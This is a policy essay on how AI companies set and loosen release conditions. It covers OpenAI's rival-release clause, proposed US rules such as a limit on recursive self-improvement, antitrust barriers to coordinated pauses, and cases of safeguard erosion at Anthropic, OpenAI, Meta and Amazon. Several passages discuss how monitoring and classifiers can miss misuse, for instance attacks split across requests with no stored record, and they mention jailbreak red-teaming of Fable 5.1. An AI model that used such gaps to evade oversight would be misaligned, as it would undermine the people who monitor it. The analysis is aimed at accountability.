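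The third condition protects little if the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of serious attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50 percent. OpenAI's could fall to 55 percent and still be more protective. The first condition is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. If five companies had the same clause and each raised the overall risk by 2 percent, each might call its own share negligible, even though together they raised it by about 10 percent.

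The reasoning also depends on the rival's model having a similar capability. A weak hacking model that anyone can download is no reason to release a much stronger one with fewer safeguards, since the weak model can't do what the stronger one can. But the clause requires only that the rival's model reach the High or Critical level, and models within one level can differ a great deal in capability.

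GLM-5.3 looks like a plausible first test. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, and its GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September with more monitoring than earlier models had.

The clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1 OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra and linking to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its newer safety practices. No replacement for the April 2025 version seems to have appeared by early December.

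### Laws that apply to every company

If every competitor has to wait, a careful company no longer loses customers to a careless one. That removes much of the private loss and also lowers r, because fewer rivals can replace the withheld use.

Amodei's November essay proposes a US law with five parts:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must have the models tested and audited.
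3. They must admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with employee-level access like those already at Anthropic.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI largely by itself.
5. Companies must pace the frontier, meaning that they develop stronger models slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Liability would make the deployer pay for some of the harm that others now bear, though a court can award damages only if somebody traces the harm to a product.

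In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards, as it can with cars, planes and drugs. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own position. The worry is fair because a large company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Lawmakers could reduce this worry by applying the rules only to models above a high level of capability.

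A US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies such as Z.ai. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, the best Chinese open model was about four months behind an American one in hacking ability. If that gap held, American companies could all wait about four months before a foreign model that anyone can download began to replace theirs. That is enough time to finish a classifier that is nearly ready, but not to learn whether two years of using a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Amodei wants to maintain the gap with export controls on chips. The US and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but wouldn't delay a release.

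### Early access for the US government

The US already has a looser arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government then forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

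If every leading company takes part, none gets ahead by skipping the 30 days. But early access alone doesn't establish how good a company's monitoring must be. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what standard officials apply or whether it is the same for every company. A company that expects its competitor to get easier treatment still has a reason to hurry. Amodei wants to replace the voluntary approach with mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research.

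### Can companies simply agree to wait?

Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want companies to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without companies losing their commercial advantage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading laboratories, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

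Any such agreement needs a way to detect violations, because a company that secretly breaks it gains a lead over those that keep it. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to detect them, and a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry.

Antitrust law is a harder problem. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the main AI companies agreed to keep a product off the market for six months, customers would have fewer choices, and a court could treat the agreement much like one to limit supply.

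An agreement among AI developers to hold back a capability may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

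There is good reason for that suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce smog, and they settled without a trial. AI companies allowed to agree on when to launch could similarly agree not to compete on expensive monitoring, and call that a common safety standard.

Companies have more freedom to share information about attacks or develop common tests, as long as each one decides for itself when to launch. Each can also publish its own release condition and let the others copy it. The safest legal way to make everyone wait is for Congress to set the condition, since a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its rivals.

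## Do release conditions weaken over time?

Some release conditions weaken without good reason, especially when safeguards annoy paying customers or rivals press ahead. But companies also loosen conditions because they have learned something, and some conditions last. Amazon's voluntary limit on police use of its face recognition seems to have lasted more than six years.

### Telling erosion from revision

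Suppose the audiobook company launches voice copying under a rule that its monitoring may miss at most 10 percent of fraudulent clips, and a year later it raises the limit to 20 percent. The change is sensible if banks have stopped accepting voices as proof of identity, so that each fraud does much less damage. But if the company raised the limit because its classifier kept failing the test, the change is an example of *erosion*, which means loosening a release condition or monitoring without new evidence that the risk has fallen.

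Outsiders usually see only the new number. Four checks help them work out what happened.

1. Did the company write the condition down beforehand? If not, there is nothing to compare the new rule with.
2. Has the evidence about the risk changed?
3. Who decided? A team that earns money from the launch has a reason to find the evidence convincing.
4. Did the company publish the change and its reasons?

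By definition, only the second check distinguishes erosion from revision. The other three help outsiders judge whether to believe the company's answer to the second check. The FDA's decision to end compulsory blood monitoring for clozapine passes all four.

A company can block fewer requests without weakening its safeguards. If a classifier gets better at recognizing harmless requests, it can flag far fewer of them and still catch as many harmful ones. To tell whether safeguards have weakened, outsiders need to know what share of harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change, which companies rarely publish.

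### How a condition wears down

A company can weaken a condition a little at a time. If the audiobook company raises its 10 percent limit by a fifth every three months, each increase will look small to anyone who compares the new version only with the one before it. After two years and eight increases, though, the limit will be 10 × 1.2⁸ ≈ 43 percent.

Exceptions can have the same effect without changing the published miss rate. Suppose the company exempts five kinds of customer from monitoring, one after another, and each accounts for 5 percent of the fraud. The miss rate among monitored customers stays at 10 percent, but the company now finds only 67.5 percent of all fraud (0.75 × 0.9), down from 90 percent.

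Monitoring is also easy to cut after launch, because it costs money every month and has no visible result when nothing goes wrong. A period without reports then looks like proof that the company never needed it. If victims report 5 percent of frauds, six months without a report are compatible with as many as 60 frauds, by the rule of three. If the company then cuts its complaints staff and hears about only 1 percent of frauds, another six months without a report are compatible with as many as 300, though the company's records would look the same.

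The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the *normalization of deviance*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but from the second shuttle flight onward it sometimes did. Each time, engineers studied the damage, decided that the rockets could tolerate it, and approved the next flight. Vaughan concluded that people had got used to the damage through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, not that managers had knowingly broken the rules to save money.

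The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the accident. That record was compatible with losing up to 12 percent of flights, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette.

### Claude Fable 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months longer. On August 7 the company announced an update that cut biology interventions by about 85 percent in its tests. In early September it released Fable 5.1, with about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. The two figures reflect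 different kinds of change, though news coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* put them side by side.

The biology update mostly made Anthropic's classifier more precise. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should catch, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained it. People can now ask about their own lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, and it gives no miss rate. The weaker model has also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's ability in biology, but outsiders can't tell whether a redirected request now gets a more useful answer than it did in June.

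The cybersecurity figure partly reflects a change in what Anthropic allows. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that customers may now use the model to find flaws in software, though not to write attacks on them. Anthropic made this change without finding that the model was less dangerous. With its safeguards off, the model had the strongest hacking ability of any Anthropic had released. Two outside organizations tested the safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks, but no one found a jailbreak of critical severity. These results are evidence that the remaining blocks work, but they don't measure what attackers might do with the flaws they can now find.

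With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also changed the 30-day storage rule for businesses. Under a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the fall. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without having their records retained.

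That interim exemption is the clearest example of a condition weakening in this release, because Anthropic gave up the old monitoring for these customers before the new monitoring existed. The danger is probably limited, because the customers are businesses and a classifier can check each request as it arrives without storing it. But someone with a stolen business login could split an attack across several requests, and Anthropic would have no record to search afterward.

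Anthropic published all of these changes, and it had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would loosen the safeguards over time. It never said what test result would justify loosening them. Customers were pressing for looser safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

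### Pictures of public figures

OpenAI built its DALL-E image generators to refuse requests for pictures of public figures. In March 2025 the company added image generation to GPT-4o and let people use it to depict adult public figures. It kept its blocks on erotic and hateful images, tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors, and let anyone opt out of being depicted.

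OpenAI explained the change in an addendum to GPT-4o's system card, citing benefits for satire, education, history and political speech. It promised to keep monitoring how people used the feature. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, said it was moving away from blanket refusals and toward preventing real-world harm.

None of those reasons is evidence that fake pictures of politicians had become less harmful, so the change meets the definition of erosion. It may still have been right, because the original rule also blocked many harmless cartoons, and a company can correct a rule that was too strict from the start. But the opt-out requires the people at risk to request protection themselves. A small-town mayor has to learn that the list exists before she can ask to be on it, and somebody may already have made a fake picture of her by then.

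### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went further than any release condition for a single product. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes its commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarized the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

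Version 3.0 removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now plans to take one set of measures whatever its competitors do, and recommends a more demanding set for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic wrote of the more demanding measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its fixed capability levels had proved ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to build some of the protections that stronger models would need, such as security against the most capable states. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

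The evidence about risk had, if anything, become more worrying. Anthropic acknowledged that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it had changed its view of whether pausing alone would help. It argued that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. This was also erosion, though Anthropic argued for it openly.

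Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. If people relied on such assurances when they decided to work for Anthropic or defend it, they lost something when the policy changed, even if the company's new reasoning is sound.

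Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher danger levels, so it could have formally kept its promise by defining them to be easy to meet. It considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also took on new duties, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months that must discuss the gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry.

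Anthropic remained cautious after it dropped the promise to pause. It held back Mythos Preview in April and postponed other launches in November. But outsiders can no longer cite a written rule to show that a pause is due. They also have more versions of the policy to track, since Anthropic published four in the first 29 months and five more between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Someone who compared the July version only with the one from May wouldn't learn that the company had once promised to pause.

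### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Meta considered face recognition for its first smart glasses before they went on sale in 2021, but was still weighing the legal and privacy risks, according to Thurrott's *Meta to Add Facial Recognition Technology to Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). Also in 2021, Meta retired the face recognition system on Facebook. It doesn't appear to have published a condition for reconsidering the feature on the glasses.

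In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add facial recognition to its smart glasses, perhaps that year, in a feature called Name Tag. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, an internal memo proposed launching it in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other things. If the report is accurate, Meta was planning the launch for when its critics would be distracted rather than waiting for the risk to fall.

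WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported in June that Meta had already put much of the code for face recognition into its phone app while saying it was still thinking the feature through. The feature, which had never been switched on, would turn each face the glasses captured into a biometric signature and compare it with signatures stored on the wearer's phone. The app would also crop and keep the faces it failed to recognize. WIRED reported that Meta removed the code the next day, by which time people had installed the app on more than 50 million phones. Meta's head of communications called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

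Meta hasn't dropped the idea of face recognition in its glasses. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed in July that it was exploring the feature. Bosworth said that blind users ask most often to know who is in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to. He added that these users want to recognize people they already know, not search a central database of strangers. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) covers an August patent that describes using face recognition to make a highlight reel of the wearer's evening, though companies patent many things they never sell. In September Meta introduced glasses without cameras, which Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) presents as an answer to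 privacy concerns. As of early December, Meta doesn't seem to have launched face recognition for the glasses or ruled it out.

Face recognition can help blind people, but that isn't new evidence about whether stalkers would use it to identify people. Matching faces on the phone gives some privacy protection but makes monitoring harder. If the signatures never reach Meta's servers, the company has no record of a wearer who uses them to follow someone. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it would ever send the data to its servers.

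### Amazon's moratorium

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition software. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd had drawn attention to evidence that such software misidentifies people with darker skin more often. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium without saying why or for how long, according to the Associated Press article *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*.

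The moratorium came into question in January 2024, when a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The company said that the software has many functions besides comparing faces and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. The FBI wouldn't say which functions it used. Amazon doesn't appear to have ended the moratorium since.

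Amazon's limit on police use of face comparison is a counterexample to the claim that voluntary limits always wear away, but it is narrower than Amazon's announcement suggested. The announcement referred to "police use" in general, while the terms of service prohibit its use only in criminal investigations and allow police to use it to find missing people. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found that the words "criminal investigations" first appeared on June 26, about two weeks after the announcement. So most of the narrowing happened at the beginning, and the rule then seems to have held. The limit was probably easier to keep because police departments were a small part of Amazon's business, so the company gave up little money.

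| Case | Written down beforehand? | Evidence that the risk had fallen? | Did the company publish the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, biology questions | Only a plan to loosen over time | A more precise classifier, but no miss rate | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, data retention | Yes, 30 days for all traffic | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, public figures | A ban, with no condition for ending it | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, promise to pause | Yes | No | Yes |
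| Meta, face recognition | No | None published | No, journalists revealed the work |
| Amazon, police moratorium | Yes, for one year | Not needed, as it stayed in place | The extension, but not the reasons |

The third check needs no column, because in every case the company decided for itself.

### Conditions that never end

Amazon's moratorium also shows the opposite problem, that a hold can continue indefinitely without review. Congress doesn't seem to have passed the rules Amazon was waiting for, and the company has named no other event that would end the moratorium. The software may have become much more accurate since 2020, or police may have found worse ways to use it, but nothing requires Amazon to check. ChatGPT's adult mode has also had no launch date and no test to pass since March.

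Drift is harder to notice than erosion because nobody has to decide anything. A company that loosens a rule has to write a new one, which a journalist can compare with the old, but it can let a deferral continue for years without changing its web page. People who would have benefited from the capability, such as someone searching for a kidnapping suspect, then have no decision to challenge.

### What might hold a condition in place

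Publishing a numerical threshold makes it easy to see when a company loosens it, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 although its detector was less accurate than the company had estimated it needed to be. Outsiders know about the gap only because OpenAI had published both figures. Anthropic's experience suggests that thresholds for what a model can do are especially hard to apply. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle how much its models help with biology, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A threshold for the monitoring, such as a maximum miss rate on planted cases, should be easier to check because the company can rerun the test in a day. The threshold also has to specify who writes the cases, since a company can meet almost any number if the test is easy enough.

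Anthropic still defines some capability thresholds with numbers. For example, one of its thresholds for automated research is met when AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and it is plausible that automation caused much of the increase. People could still disagree about what would have happened without the automation.

The evidence for expiry dates comes mostly from Amazon. Because its restriction was limited to one year, the company had to decide again in 2021, and it chose to continue. It doesn't seem to have announced another decision since it removed the date. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people revisit a question when they have a deadline. The effect also depends on what happens if the company does nothing by the expiry date. If the capability launches automatically, a company that puts off the decision ends up launching.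 The date is easy to ignore if the restriction simply continues. A company could avoid both problems by keeping the restriction in place and committing to publish its reasons for any extension.

Outside evaluators with inside access could check the number and the test behind it, but there seems to be no public case yet of one stopping a company from loosening a condition. Anthropic didn't give evaluators employee-level access until the fall of 2026. Its policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and none of its models met them in February. The better evidence comes from outsiders who didn't need permission. WIRED's reporters read the code in Meta's app, and Meta removed that code within a day. Such outsiders can inspect what a company puts on people's phones or on websites, but not a classifier's miss rate or how many staff work the night shift.

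Legal duties have the strongest record of lasting, as the long life of the clozapine rule suggests. The Fable 5.1 release allows a small comparison. Anthropic suspended its own data retention rule for some customers but added an invisible watermark to the model's text. It attributes the watermark to the EU's AI Act and a code of practice it signed in July, which applied to models released after August 2. But the watermark reportedly has no drawback for users, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept an unpopular safeguard for the same reason.

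Laws can also require companies to pass the fourth check. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But the company largely chooses what the framework requires, and Anthropic covers such laws in a separate document from its voluntary policy. Lawmakers can loosen duties too. The EU postponed the AI Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems, but it had to pass an amendment in public to do so, whereas a company can change a voluntary condition by revising the policy on its website.
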